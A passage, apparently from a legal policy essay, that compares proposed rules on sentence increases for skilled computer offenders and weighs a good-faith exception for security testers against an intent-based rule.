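| Good-faith exception | No increase | Increase still possible | Increase stays |
| Skill must make the crime possible | Increase stays | No increase | Increase stays |
| Credit for disclosure | Cancels the increase if she reported fully | Only if she confessed first | Only if he confessed first |

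None of the three helps the engineer in the last column, who must rely on the judge, as Hutchins did. The first two work well together because they protect different people and neither would spare a skilled fraudster whose training mattered to the crime.

Applying the increase only when the offender intended to harm someone or to gain from a victim's loss would be simpler than a good-faith exception and might achieve most of the same results. Judges already decide questions of intent in most cases, and a tester would not have to prove that she met every condition of a research policy. Some people who broke into systems out of curiosity would avoid the increase, but they would still face the ordinary sentence.
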